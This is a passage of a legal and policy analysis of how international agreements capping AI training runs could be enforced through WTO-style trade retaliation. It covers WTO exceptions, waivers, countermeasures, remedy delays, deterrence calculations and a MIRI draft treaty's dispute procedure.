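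*Soda Pop!*, a 2006 blog post written when the ruling appeared, took it to mean that panels would never apply international law from outside the WTO. Davey and Sapir think the Appellate Body reached the right result but reasoned badly. A panel that interprets another treaty to decide a WTO claim does not settle the dispute under that treaty. WTO adjudicators had already interpreted an outside treaty in the banana dispute. Members had granted Europe a waiver for measures "required" by the Lomé Convention, its treaty with former colonies, so the adjudicators had to work out what the convention required.

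Davey and Sapir have the stronger argument, but it would only partly help the 19 states. A panel could read the AI agreement if a WTO provision made it relevant, and the states would still have to find that provision.

### The exceptions already in WTO law

Under the 2006 ruling, Article XX(d) covers treaty rules that a country has made part of its own law. If a party to an AI agreement wrote the agreed safety tests into its legislation, it could try to use this exception to justify stopping untested AI products at the border. It could not use the exception to justify a retaliatory tariff on wine, because the wine importer has broken no domestic law.

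The exceptions for health and conservation can justify some pressure on foreign governments. US–Shrimp concerned a United States ban on shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban served conservation, but found that the United States had applied it unfairly, for example by turning away shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boats used turtle-safe nets. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld a more flexible version.

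Mexico cited these rulings in its defence. The Appellate Body replied that the United States had relied on the conservation exception and had not claimed to be enforcing another country's treaty obligations. Import rules on AI would therefore need to be closely connected to the danger they address. A government might justify a ban on an unsafe model as a health measure, but a tariff on cars would protect people from the model only by putting pressure on the model's home government.

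Most of the security exception requires an emergency or a military connection, but Article XXI(c) covers action a member takes to meet its obligations under the United Nations Charter for maintaining peace and security. An AI agreement would not create a Charter obligation merely because states had negotiated it at the UN. States would need something like a binding Security Council decision ordering sanctions. Any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) could veto such a decision, so the clause is useful mainly against states that none of them wants to protect.

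### A waiver, as for conflict diamonds

WTO members can also waive a rule. The Kimberley Process, a certification scheme launched in 2003, is meant to keep diamonds that finance rebel groups out of world trade. Participating countries certify their rough diamonds and ban trade in them with non-participants, which looks like both a quantitative restriction and a breach of most-favoured-nation treatment. In May 2003 WTO members waived the relevant GATT rules for the participants that had asked for a waiver, and have since extended it several times. They left open whether the bans would have been lawful without it.

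A waiver formally needs the votes of three-quarters of the members, about 125 of 166. In practice members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a waiver. The decision to grant one must also identify exceptional circumstances and set an end date.

Conflict diamonds were an easy subject for a waiver because hardly any government wanted to defend the trade. A United Nations press release records that the General Assembly adopted a resolution on them without a vote in its 2024–25 session. Yet when the scheme's delegates from 86 countries met in November 2025, they failed for the third year running to agree on a wider definition of a conflict diamond, according to *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamond reform* (2025).

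Russia had earlier refused to let the scheme discuss how the war in Ukraine affected the diamond trade, so the EU, in coordination with the G7, banned Russian diamonds outside the scheme (EEAS, *Kimberley Process*, 2024). Because Russia belongs to the scheme, a waiver for bans on non-participants does not cover the EU's ban.

If the parties to an AI agreement waited for a breach before asking for a waiver, the state they wanted to punish could object. They would do better to ask when the agreement began, and to seek a waiver that covers measures against parties as well as outsiders. Even then, a government that did not intend to join would have good reason to refuse. The Kimberley waiver covers only rough diamonds, so a waiver that let states tax any product in response to an AI breach would be a much larger request.

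### Consent written into the AI agreement

The parties could instead agree among themselves that if a tribunal finds one of them in breach, the others may raise tariffs on its goods up to a stated limit. The violator could hardly call this unfair, since it had accepted the terms, but a WTO panel might not give effect to them.

In Mexico–Soft Drinks, the Appellate Body left open whether another treaty could ever stop a panel from hearing a case. Davey and Sapir consider whether panels should enforce a government's promise, made in a regional agreement, not to take certain disputes to the WTO. They find it a close question, but would have panels enforce the promise only if WTO members had approved it through a waiver, because all members have an interest in how panels interpret the rules and a private deal would shut them out. In a later case, Peru relied on a trade agreement with Guatemala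 to defend a duty on farm products. The Appellate Body said in 2015 that members who want to change their WTO obligations must use the WTO's own procedures.

Consent might still work in practice, because the violator is the only state with much reason to sue. A tariff aimed at one violator does little harm to other WTO members, whose exporters may even gain sales. The violator would have to break a second promise to sue, which offers some protection, but a government that has already broken a cap on training runs may also be willing to break its promise not to sue.

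The parties could avoid the problem by withdrawing benefits that WTO law never required them to give. Roessler points out in *Mexico*, a comment on the case, that Mexico could have denied American goods their preferential NAFTA tariffs, but chose to suspend a WTO obligation instead. Suppose two parties to an AI agreement also have a free trade agreement, under which they charge each other no duty on cars while charging other WTO members 8 per cent. If the free trade agreement allowed it, one party could respond to an AI breach by charging the other the same 8 per cent, without breaching WTO law. The United States and China have no free trade agreement, so neither could do this to the other. They could still make access to shared safety research or computing power depend on compliance.

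### Adding the agreement to the WTO's list

The WTO has a list of plurilateral agreements, such as the one on government procurement, that bind only the members that sign them. If members added an AI agreement to the list, and its parties chose to apply the DSU to it, an injured party could bring a case before a panel and eventually ask for authorization to retaliate against ordinary goods.

TRIPS is a precedent for bringing a new subject into the system. It let governments answer a failure to protect patents with tariffs on unrelated products. But negotiators secured it in the Uruguay Round, where governments had to accept TRIPS to get the rest of the package.

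Adding a plurilateral agreement to the WTO's list requires the consensus of all members, including those that will never join it. It must also be a trade agreement, and a cap on training runs does not obviously qualify. Members have not yet agreed to add even the Agreement on Electronic Commerce. Adding an AI agreement would not solve the problem of blocked appeals unless its parties also agreed on a substitute for the Appellate Body.

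### Countermeasures under general international law

The case for countermeasures is stronger here than for breaches of WTO law, because Article 23 of the DSU does not mention other treaties. Some lawyers infer that governments kept their right to suspend trade obligations in response to breaches of those treaties, since silence is not enough to presume that they gave up such an important means of enforcement.

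Past practice does not settle the question. In 1974 West Germany restricted Icelandic fish in its ports and told the GATT Council that this was a lawful response to Iceland's violations of the law of the sea and of a judgment by the International Court of Justice. Iceland replied that the GATT could deal only with GATT matters. No other government took a position.

The main obstacle is again Mexico–Soft Drinks. A panel that refuses to decide whether the other state broke the AI agreement cannot accept the defence. Davey and Sapir's criticism suggests that the panel could avoid this problem by examining the AI agreement only as a step towards its WTO ruling. A finding by the AI agreement's own tribunal would make that step easier.

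The retaliating state must also have been legally injured by the breach. The UN's International Law Commission treats every party to a treaty as injured when one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others, as with a disarmament treaty. A secret training run far above the cap might meet that test, but a late incident report would not.

None of this helps against a state that never joined the AI agreement. However dangerous its AI development may be, that state has breached no obligation unless it has violated some other rule of international law.

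| Route | What it needs | Who could block it | Could it reach a non-party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General exceptions | An import rule closely tied to a danger | A panel, if the rule fails the tests | Yes |
| UN Charter clause | In practice, a binding Security Council decision | Any permanent member | Yes |
| WTO waiver | Three-quarters of members, or consensus in practice | In practice, any member | Yes, if the waiver covers it |
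| Consent in the AI agreement | A clear clause that the violator accepted | The violator, if it sues and the panel ignores the clause | No |
| The WTO's own list | Consensus of all members | Any member | No |
| Countermeasures | An earlier breach and a panel willing to consider it | A panel that declines to look at the AI agreement | No |

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose using trade against both violators and outsiders. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards for regulating advanced civilian AI and certify the countries that met them. It would judge national regulators, who would continue to supervise companies, so that technical secrets would be kept from international inspectors.

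Members would ban goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. In the stronger version, a country would have to adopt these trade restrictions to be certified. Trager and colleagues want this because governments usually leave the cost of punishing violators to others. Under their rule, a government that failed to enforce the restrictions could lose its own market access.

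The plan is modeled partly on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states supervise their airlines, and the United States can bar airlines from countries that fall short. The comparison shows that certification can influence governments, but it is weak evidence that the plan would be lawful under WTO rules. WTO services rules exclude air traffic rights, so the American policy never had to satisfy them, whereas a ban on goods would have to satisfy the WTO's rules on trade in goods.

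In an appendix, Trager and colleagues conclude that the restrictions are, on first inspection, compatible with trade law, citing the general exceptions, the security exceptions and the TBT Agreement. They also think the restrictions would probably pass the necessity test if they were effective, because they would follow internationally agreed standards.

That conclusion is reasonable for a narrow ban, such as one on models that have not undergone the agreed tests of whether they help users make pathogens. International standards would strengthen the case for it, but only if the standard-setting body was open to all WTO members. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the Appellate Body declined to treat a standard as international because not every member could join the body that set it. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organization might start with a small group of states, which would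 put this advantage at risk.

Governments may also disagree about which models need strict oversight. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), finds that proposed thresholds for regulation range from 10^21 to 10^25 computing operations in training, a ten-thousandfold difference. A country outside the scheme could cite that disagreement to argue that a less restrictive rule would be enough.

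The claim is much weaker for the full plan. A washing machine designed with the help of a model from an uncertified country is no more dangerous than any other, so banning it reduces the risk only if the ban persuades that country to change its laws. US–Shrimp allows some pressure of this kind, but it also shows a flaw in certifying countries. A developer in an uncertified country could pass every safety test and still lose its export market, much like the shrimp boats that used turtle-safe nets.

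The requirement to enforce the bans creates another difficulty. A country that regulated its own AI companies perfectly but refused to ban other countries' goods would lose its certificate, and members would then ban its products too. Protecting health could hardly justify that ban, since the country's AI would be as safe as anyone else's.

The security exceptions would not fill these gaps. Trager and colleagues quote the words that let a state take action "which it considers necessary", but do not discuss the rulings since 2019 that require a real emergency. They also mention the UN Charter clause without explaining where the Charter obligation would come from. The appendix does not discuss Mexico–Soft Drinks either.

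Trager and colleagues see it as an advantage that their plan needs no treaty. That would make the plan quicker to set up but rule out some legal defences. Without a binding agreement, an uncertified country has neither consented to trade restrictions nor broken an obligation that could justify countermeasures. WTO members restricting trade would have to rely on the general exceptions or obtain a waiver.

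They could improve their chances by banning only AI products that pose a specific danger and by letting developers in uncertified countries qualify through independent audits. But this would put less pressure on governments that refuse to regulate, because their most careful companies could keep exporting.

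## Can retaliation come in time when the harm cannot be undone?

Under WTO rules, a government that removes an unlawful measure by its compliance deadline owes nothing for the years in which it broke the rules. If it keeps the measure, the government that won the case may retaliate, but only for harm that continues after the deadline. This works well enough for a tariff, because even a late repeal helps exporters, but an AI training run may be over before a panel has met.

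### What the loser owes for the years of breach

General international law is stricter than trade law. Vidigal quotes the standard of the Permanent Court of International Justice, under which a state must "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act", for example by returning property or paying compensation. According to Vidigal, the GATT's secretariat largely built trade law's present system of remedies in the 1950s and 1960s from a handful of early cases.

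*The Remedy Gap* (Brewster 2011) describes the result as an option to break trade rules for as long as the litigation lasts. Governments have little reason to give up that option early unless the other side compensates them. Even a government that thinks its measure is lawful bargains knowing it can keep the measure until the case ends. Respondents therefore have a reason to fight cases they expect to lose, which may help explain why complainants win so often.

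Ecuador took more than 20 years to get the European banana rules changed and never received compensation for the trade it lost, according to *Informing WTO Reform* (Hoekman, Mavroidis and Saluste, 2020).

### Australia–Leather

A WTO panel departed from this approach in January 2000. In 1997 Australia had agreed to give A$30 million to Howe, its only producer of leather for cars. A first panel found that the money was a prohibited export subsidy and gave Australia 90 days to withdraw it. On 14 September 1999 Howe repaid A$8.065 million, and on the same day Australia lent Howe's parent company A$13.65 million on non-commercial terms.

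*Australia* (2000), the WTO compliance panel's report, records that the United States wanted Australia to recover only the part of the grant that related to the future. Australia argued that it had to recover nothing, or at most the A$8.065 million it regarded as that part. The panel rejected both positions, reasoning that any repayment of a past subsidy is retrospective, however the money is divided between years. The subsidies agreement required Australia to "withdraw the subsidy", and for a one-off payment those words would have no effect unless the company gave the money back. Howe therefore had to repay the whole grant, though without interest. The panel also found that the loan had cancelled out the partial repayment.

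Later panels have not followed this ruling. It relied on wording that applies only to prohibited subsidies. For other breaches, the losing government must bring its measure "into conformity" under the DSU, and the panel did not decide whether this could ever require a retroactive remedy. The Appellate Body never reviewed the reasoning, because the two governments had agreed beforehand not to appeal.

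The United States, Australia and the European Communities also all argued against the remedy in this case. A government that pays subsidies has good reason not to ask for a remedy that others could use against it. Goh and Ziegler (2003) also argue that the remedy had no basis in GATT practice.

### How long disputes take

Reich's *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system* measures the time from a complaint to a binding ruling. The average was 23.2 months for complaints filed from 1995 to 1999 and 28 months for those filed from 2007 to 2011. For eight complaints filed in 2013 it was 33.8 months.

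Disputes became slower even though governments were filing fewer of them. Panels often blamed a shortage of experienced lawyers in the WTO's secretariat. The panel in US–Washing Machines was formed in June 2014, and six months later its chair reported that this shortage had delayed the start of its work. Brewster adds that respondents can slow a case by raising more defences and submitting more documents, and cites two trade lawyers who had heard governments' lawyers openly say they were taking every delay they could.

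Getting permission to retaliate takes even longer. In the table below, the date of the washing-machine complaint comes from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, and the dates of the awards come from Vidigal.

| Dispute | Complaint | Award on retaliation | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Gambling | March 2003 | December 2007 | 4 years 9 months |
| US–Washing Machines | August 2013 | February 2019 | 5 years 5 months |
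| US–COOL | December 2008 | December 2015 | 7 years |
| Airbus subsidies | October 2004 | October 2019 | 15 years |

Only the most stubborn disputes get this far, so these times are not typical of WTO cases, but they are a fair guide to what happens when a government does not want to comply. Some early cases were quicker, such as the one over hormone-treated beef, which took less than four years.

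### A training run above the cap

Suppose again that 20 states have capped the size of AI training runs, copied the WTO's method of enforcement, and set up a working appeal court. With its government's approval, a company in state X starts a run at three times the cap. State Y learns of it on the first day and complains at once. The run takes four months, and the company releases the model two months later.

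The calendar below uses the average length of each stage in WTO disputes from 1995 to July 2020, as Hoekman and colleagues report them. It has no gaps between stages and assumes the arbitrators who set the amount of retaliation keep to their 60-day limit. The leading AI developers now release frontier models every few months, so the last column assumes X's company releases one every four months after the first.

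| Month | The dispute | Models released so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Y complains, and the run begins | 0 |
| 4 | X and Y are still in talks, and the run ends | 0 |
| 5 | The member states set up a panel | 0 |
| 6 | The panel is at work | 1 |
| 23 | The panel rules against X, and X appeals | 5 |
| 27 | Y wins the appeal, and the ruling becomes binding | 6 |
| 38 | The compliance period ends, and X claims to have complied | 9 |
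| 52 | A compliance panel rules against X, and X appeals again | 12 |
| 57 | Y wins the second appeal | 13 |
| 59 | Arbitrators set the amount, and Y can retaliate | 14 |

The five-year figure is a rough estimate because it adds up averages from different sets of cases, but it is not pessimistic compared with the disputes in the first table. If X admitted that it had not complied, Y could retaliate at about month 40. Even if everyone kept to the DSU's time limits, Y would wait about two and a half years. As the WTO now stands, X could stop the case for good by appealing in month 23.

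### Which harms a state can undo

Y might never get to retaliate, because X could argue that the breach ended with the run in month 4. Matsushita and colleagues explain that a WTO panel may still rule an expired measure unlawful, but that recommending its withdrawal would make no sense because it no longer exists.

A GATT panel faced this problem in 1992, after Norway had awarded a contract for toll equipment for Trondheim in breach of the rules on government purchases. The panel recognized that the usual remedy was unsatisfactory but declined to recommend another, according to the WTO report on Australian leather.

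Some breaches of an AI agreement would be as easy to end as a tariff. If X tested foreign models more harshly than its own, it could change the tests. Foreign developers would not recover the sales they had lost, but they could start selling again.

A completed training run is harder to undo because it leaves a usable model. X could order the company to delete the weights, but Y would need a way to check that no copy remained. The company's engineers would also remember how they had trained the model and might already have used it to build the next one.

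If the company had published the weights, X could not recall them even if it wanted to, because anyone could have downloaded a copy. The important deadline is therefore month 6, when the company releases the model, or month 4 if the finished model is dangerous even before release.

The drafters of an AI agreement could deal with X's argument by forbidding states to let anyone keep or use a model trained above the cap. The breach would then continue for as long as the model existed, and X could comply only by having it deleted. This resembles the ruling in Australia–Leather, where ending the subsidy contract was not enough. The Australian loan suggests that X might try to evade this requirement. X's company could train a smaller model on the forbidden model's answers before deleting the forbidden one.

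### Faster panels and earlier retaliation

The WTO already has a fast procedure for prohibited subsidies. Under Article 4 of the subsidies agreement, the complainant can ask for a panel after 30 days of talks, and the panel should report within 90 days of its composition. The panel also sets the deadline for withdrawing the subsidy, and that deadline replaces the usual compliance period.

Australia–Leather shows how much time this can save. The United States complained on 4 May 1998, according to the WTO's *Australia* (2017), a reprint of the first panel's report. It had a binding ruling 13 months later, and Australia's deadline to comply fell 16 months after the complaint. But the panel's report came more than 11 months after the United States had asked for a panel, even though neither side appealed. At the same speed, Y would get its binding ruling nine months after the training run ended.

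In the review of the DSU that began in 1997, some WTO members proposed faster procedures for certain disputes. Reich notes that the chairman's draft of May 2003 left this idea out for lack of support, though it included changes to compensation and to the order of the steps after a ruling. According to Taylor, Korea, Ecuador, Mexico and the African Group made major proposals on remedies. Members never agreed on a final text.

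Regional trade agreements often allow faster retaliation than the WTO does. Vidigal finds that most give the loser far less than 15 months to comply. Many also let the winner retaliate as soon as that period ends if it judges that the loser has not complied. A loser that objects must then go to a tribunal. In Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, Uruguay retaliated against Argentina in a dispute over remoulded tyres, and the bloc's court reviewed the size of the retaliation afterwards. Such a rule would let Y retaliate in month 38 instead of month 59, but X's company would still have released nine models.

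### Orders before the final ruling

Since no full trial is likely to finish within four months, an AI tribunal would need the power to act before deciding the case. Brewster proposes preliminary injunctions for the WTO. A panel would initially assess the complaint at the start of a case. If the complainant seemed likely to win, the panel would order the respondent to suspend its measure, and authorize retaliation during the litigation if the respondent refused. The panel could adjust the amount of retaliation to the complainant's chances of winning.

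If a tribunal ordered X within a month to halt the run, three months of training would remain. But the WTO takes about five months just to set up a panel, so the AI agreement would need judges already in office.

Y would also have to discover the run in time. If it found out in month 5, the tribunal could still forbid the company from releasing the model or copying its weights. If X ignored the order, tariffs that began in month 2 would hardly hurt X before the run ended.

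The agreement could instead impose a standstill duty, requiring X to pause the run as soon as another party complained. This would avoid waiting weeks for a tribunal's first assessment. But Y could complain without good evidence, simply to hold back a competitor. To reduce that risk, the agreement could end the standstill after 30 days unless the tribunal extended it, and make Y pay for the delay if the complaint proved baseless.

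### Paying for harm already done

Retroactive damages would make a violator liable for the whole period of its breach. Suppose X's unlawful tariff costs Y $10 million a month and X repeals it in month 38, at the end of the compliance period. Under present rules X owes nothing. If damages ran from the day of the complaint and X still owed them after complying, Y could retaliate for $380 million.

Some reformers want retroactive damages only for governments that miss the deadline. Brewster shows that this would do little to reduce delay, because a government that planned to comply at the last moment would still owe nothing and so have no reason to comply earlier.

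Brewster also has doubts about penalizing violators even after they comply. Governments might avoid new policies that were probably lawful, for fear of a large penalty if a panel disagreed. This could be a particular problem for developing countries. Brewster reports that nearly all trade scholars want retaliation to depend on a continuing refusal to comply. That condition makes less sense for a training run, which X can finish long before anyone rules on it.

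Each party could also pay a deposit into a neutral account when it joined, and the tribunal would distribute a violator's share to the others. Y could then collect without X's cooperation and without taxing its own importers. Brewster notes in a footnote that states would almost certainly have to refill such bonds at some point. A deposit would not speed up the ruling, so Y would still wait until month 27 for the money.

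### Does speed cost accuracy?

The compliance panel in Australia–Leather took just over three months. It saved time by holding one meeting with the parties instead of the usual two and, with their agreement, not showing them a draft for comment. The European Communities protested that third parties received only half of the written arguments. Mexico said that it could not respond in time because nobody had translated the arguments. The panel then ordered a remedy that neither side had asked for, and nobody could appeal the ruling.

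An AI tribunal would face harder questions of fact, such as how much computing power a secret run had used. Even slow procedures do not guarantee good evidence. Reich found that the WTO's Appellate Body could not complete its legal analysis in 27 of its 122 decisions from 1995 to 2015. In those cases, it had reversed a panel's interpretation, but the panel had not established the facts needed to finish the analysis.

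A temporary order needs less certainty than a final ruling because the tribunal can lift it. How much less depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that the run breaks the cap, H the harm if an unlawful run continues, and C the cost of pausing a lawful one. A pause is worthwhile if

pH > (1 − p)C

For an ordinary tariff, H and C might be about equal, so the panel should act if a breach is more likely than not, which is close to Brewster's test. If a pause would cost X's company $50 million and an unlawful run would do $1 billion of harm, the tribunal should order the pause once the probability of a breach exceeds about 5 per cent.

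Nobody can measure H for an AI model with any confidence, so a tribunal that accepted very high estimates could halt lawful runs on weak evidence. A low threshold would be easier to justify for a pause of a few weeks than for one of a year.

### Can a late penalty deter?

A penalty that would come after the harm can still prevent it. If X expected heavy retaliation in month 59, it might never approve the run.

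WTO remedies are badly suited to harm that cannot be undone. Retaliation ends when the breach ends, so a finished training run might carry no penalty at all. Governments also care less than companies do about distant costs, according to Brewster. Leaders who approve a training run get its benefits at once, and by month 59 a later government may have to deal with the tariffs. Brewster thinks democracies are particularly prone to this, though leaders elsewhere may also discount costs several years away.

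Deterrence would work better if the agreement fixed a penalty for a completed breach in advance and made it payable soon after the first ruling. Even then, the penalty would do little to deter a government that expected to keep the run secret. The risk of discovery would matter more to that government than the date of the penalty. Y would need to find the run before the company published the weights.

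## Would proportionate retaliation deter a breach of an AI agreement?

If a state expects to gain more from an oversized training run than it would lose through retaliation, the threat of retaliation will not deter it. Retaliation under WTO rules would probably be too small, because arbitrators usually limit it to the value of the trade the complainant lost, and an unsafe training run may not reduce anyone's exports.

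### The gain from a breach and the expected penalty

Let p be the chance that other states discover the run and win a ruling that X cannot block. Let C be what retaliation costs X each year, T the number of years it lasts, and G the value of the run to X. The threat deters X only if

pCT > G

Suppose X thinks the model will be worth $20 billion. X puts the chance of discovery at 50 per cent and the chance of then losing the case at 80 per cent, so p is 0.4. If retaliation would cost X $1 billion a year for five years, the expected penalty is $2 billion, and X goes ahead. Retaliation would have to cost $10 billion a year to deter X. The largest WTO award, over Airbus, covered about $7.5 billion of trade a year. Tariffs usually cost the target less than the value of the trade they cover, because exporters can sell some of the goods elsewhere.

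Delay raises the amount of retaliation needed. On the WTO's usual timetable, retaliation would start almost five years after the run began. If X discounts future costs by 10 per cent a year, those five years of retaliation count for less than half their face value, and deterring X would take about $21 billion a year. If inspections raised the chance of discovery from 50 to 95 per cent, the retaliation needed would fall by almost half.

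These figures are invented, and G may not have a monetary value. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) discuss a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when a state thinks its survival is at stake.

Damage to X's reputation could add to the penalty. It would also come sooner, because other governments could react to a panel's findings without waiting for an award. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects reputation to be great powers' main reason to comply, since they would face only minor material penalties. But a good reputation matters most to a state that expects to keep gaining from trade with others, and Finke is unsure whether states with advanced AI will.

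### Other ways to set the penalty

If X used its model secretly for military planning, state Y could claim nothing under the equivalence standard. If X's company sold the model and took $200 million a year of business from Y's developers, Y could claim that amount. But the claim would depend on the model's sales, so a harmless model that sold well would attract a larger penalty than a dangerous one used in secret. States without AI companies could claim nothing, though they would share the danger.

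Arbitrators in some subsidy cases used the size of the subsidy instead. The equivalent here would be the money spent on the training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a ban on runs above 10^24 computing operations. It lists the speed of an Nvidia H100 chip as 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, just under 600 chips could finish a run of three times the cap in four months. If each chip rented for $3 an hour, the computing would cost about $5 million. Salaries and earlier experiments would add to that, but the total would still be far less than a gain of $20 billion.

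A penalty based on expected harm would fit the agreement's purpose better, but nobody could agree on the amount. If the run added a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, the expected harm would be $10 billion, but at 1 in 100,000 it would be $100 million.

The parties could avoid this argument by agreeing on a schedule of retaliation when they sign. For example, they could allow $5 billion of retaliation a year for a run at twice the cap, and another $5 billion for each additional multiple. If a run reached three times the cap, the injured parties could then retaliate by $10 billion a year, and the tribunal would only have to establish how large the run was.

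| Basis for the penalty | Amount in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Y's lost exports | Nothing, or $200 million a year | Measures sales, not danger |
| Cost of the run | About $5 million for computing | Far below the gain |
| X's gain | $20 billion | Outsiders cannot observe it |
| Expected harm | $100 million to $10 billion | Depends on a probability nobody can measure |
| Agreed schedule | $10 billion a year | Governments may agree only to low rates |

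A schedule seems the most practical of these, but a rich state might treat a fixed penalty as a licence fee. The parties could discourage that by raising the penalty every few months until X deleted the model.

### The WTO's agreement on fishing subsidies

WTO members have already adopted trade remedies for a harm that is mostly not commercial. Their Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for most fishing of overfished stocks, and for fishing in parts of the high seas that no regional body manages. It took effect on 15 September 2025, according to IISD's *Milestone Reached as WTO Global Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies Enters Into Force*. MercoPress (2025) reported that 35.5 per cent of the world's fish stocks were overfished in 2021, up from 10 per cent in 1974, and that about $22 billion of the $35 billion in annual fishing subsidies was harmful.

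A member that breaks one of the bans faces the WTO's fast procedure for prohibited subsidies. Before the agreement took effect, the legal and policy scholars Auld, Del Savio and Feris (2024) predicted in *An Environmental Agreement in a Trade Court* that much of it would be hard to enforce.

Their main objection is that a subsidy can deplete a fish stock over many years without reducing any one country's exports. No government then has much reason to pay for a lawsuit and impose tariffs that raise prices for its own consumers. Even if one sued and won, arbitrators who followed the award on American cotton subsidies would look for lost trade and might find none. Coastal developing countries suffer most from overfishing, but many have fishing agreements with the governments that pay the largest subsidies. The governments that pay these subsidies hesitate to sue one another because they could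 be sued in turn.

The WTO prefers that the winner of a dispute retaliate under the agreement the loser breached. That would be absurd here, because the winner would have to lift its own ban on harmful subsidies, which would deplete the stocks further. Under an AI agreement, Y would similarly answer X's oversized training run with one of its own.

A subsidy that a government pays only once, such as one to build a boat, might escape any remedy, as might a finished training run. Auld and colleagues therefore want a remedy for past breaches, though they think it should aim at compliance, not punishment. They prefer remedies that repair the damage, such as having the violator train the complainant's fisheries inspectors or pay for surveys of its fish stocks. Similarly, if X published a model that helped criminals attack hospital computers, an AI tribunal could order X to pay for securing those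 computers.

Auld and colleagues also suggest letting governments with an interest in a case retaliate together, and letting panels halt a subsidy if there is initial evidence of irreversible harm. In 2017 Iceland, New Zealand and Pakistan proposed closing ports to a violator's fishing vessels. Parties to an AI agreement could similarly cut off a violator's supply of chips, which would punish the first breach and make a second harder.

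The fisheries agreement may still do some good without retaliation. Earlier voluntary guidelines had little effect, but the negotiations for a binding agreement had already led some governments to change their policies. Members must also report every year which vessels they find fishing illegally (Pew Charitable Trusts, *new fisheries subsidies deal now needs implementation*, 2025). An AI agreement would need such reporting even more, because breaches would be easier to hide.

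### Where AI disputes differ from trade disputes

X could hide 600 chips among the many thousands in an ordinary data centre, whereas a government cannot keep a tariff secret from the exporters who pay it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, by running a secret weapons programme that defectors eventually exposed.

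Detection may also become harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls each year to a third of what it was. If that continued for four years, seven chips could do the work of the 600. The MIRI draft requires monitoring only for clusters larger than 16 H100s, which is one reason it also restricts research into better training methods. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call the level of computing power at which a control stops working its "enforcement breaking point".

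Trade retaliation also depends on the countries having trade to restrict. At the tariff rates the United States and China imposed on each other's goods in April 2025, permission to add another tariff would have been almost worthless. Retaliation would be a stronger threat under an AI agreement between the two countries if they were trading freely when it began.

The WTO has many members, and a government that loses one case may need the same rules to win another. An agreement on the most advanced AI would depend mainly on the United States and China. That could make it easier to negotiate, since research cited in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) suggests that rivals cooperate more readily when they are few and share a large stake. But a neutral judge would be harder to find. *The Closing Window* (2026) envisages each power bringing in its own allies, who might then take sides in a dispute.

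The stakes could also be much higher than in most trade cases. If so, Y's strongest threat would probably be to resume its own AI development. Gan models this threat with a leading country and a follower six months behind, which agree to pause but both keep adding computing power. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it cheats two years later, which gives the leader less time to find out and respond.

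In the model, the agreement lasts as long as each side gains at least as much from the pause as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs it. With Gan's figures, the agreement lasts 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the agreement can't work even at the start. Gan assumed the payoffs and offers the figures only as an illustration. Still, a binding WTO ruling would take about 27 months after a complaint, far more time than the leader would have in which to respond.

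### The case for the WTO model

The WTO model can be useful even when its penalties are small. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

If q is the chance that the other state holds back, a state does better by holding back when 10q > 2q + (1 − q), which simplifies to q > 1/9, so it would need very little trust to cooperate. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, q would have to be above 1/2. If it were worth 10 or more, the state would race however much it trusted the other, unless a penalty deterred it.

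A false accusation could destroy an agreement that both sides wanted to keep. A neutral tribunal could prevent that by clearing an innocent state. Retaliation would matter most when racing alone was only slightly more attractive than cooperating. For example, if racing alone were worth 11 and cooperating 10, an expected penalty above 1 would be enough to deter a state that was sure the other would hold back.

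The cap on retaliation also limits escalation. A tariff is a more believable threat than an air strike on a data centre. *The Closing Window* warns that leaders might be unwilling to use force against a violator, but adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably enforce the rules on others.

Under the WTO's rules, retaliation also has to stop when the losing country complies. The Iran nuclear deal suggests why this matters. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Wasil and colleagues describe how Iran then reduced its compliance as the sanctions increased. A WTO-style rule would have made clear that the new sanctions were unauthorized, though it might not have kept the United States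 in the deal.

### What drafters of AI agreements propose

The MIRI draft takes its dispute procedure largely from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. An Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, can order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

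These steps suit a training run much better than the WTO's do. A state could repeat the breach while paying higher tariffs, but not easily after surrendering its chips. Scher and colleagues chose such short deadlines because they hoped governments would wait for a ruling before acting.

But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently veto an inspection or a finding against itself, as losing governments could under the GATT. Each could still use its own intelligence services to check on the other. If one found credible evidence of a violation, the draft would let it take Protective Actions, including sabotage and military strikes, without the Council's approval. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, normally after trade restrictions and other sanctions, and the Council reviews them only afterwards. The draft therefore lets the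 injured state judge its own case, which the WTO's rules on authorization were meant to prevent.

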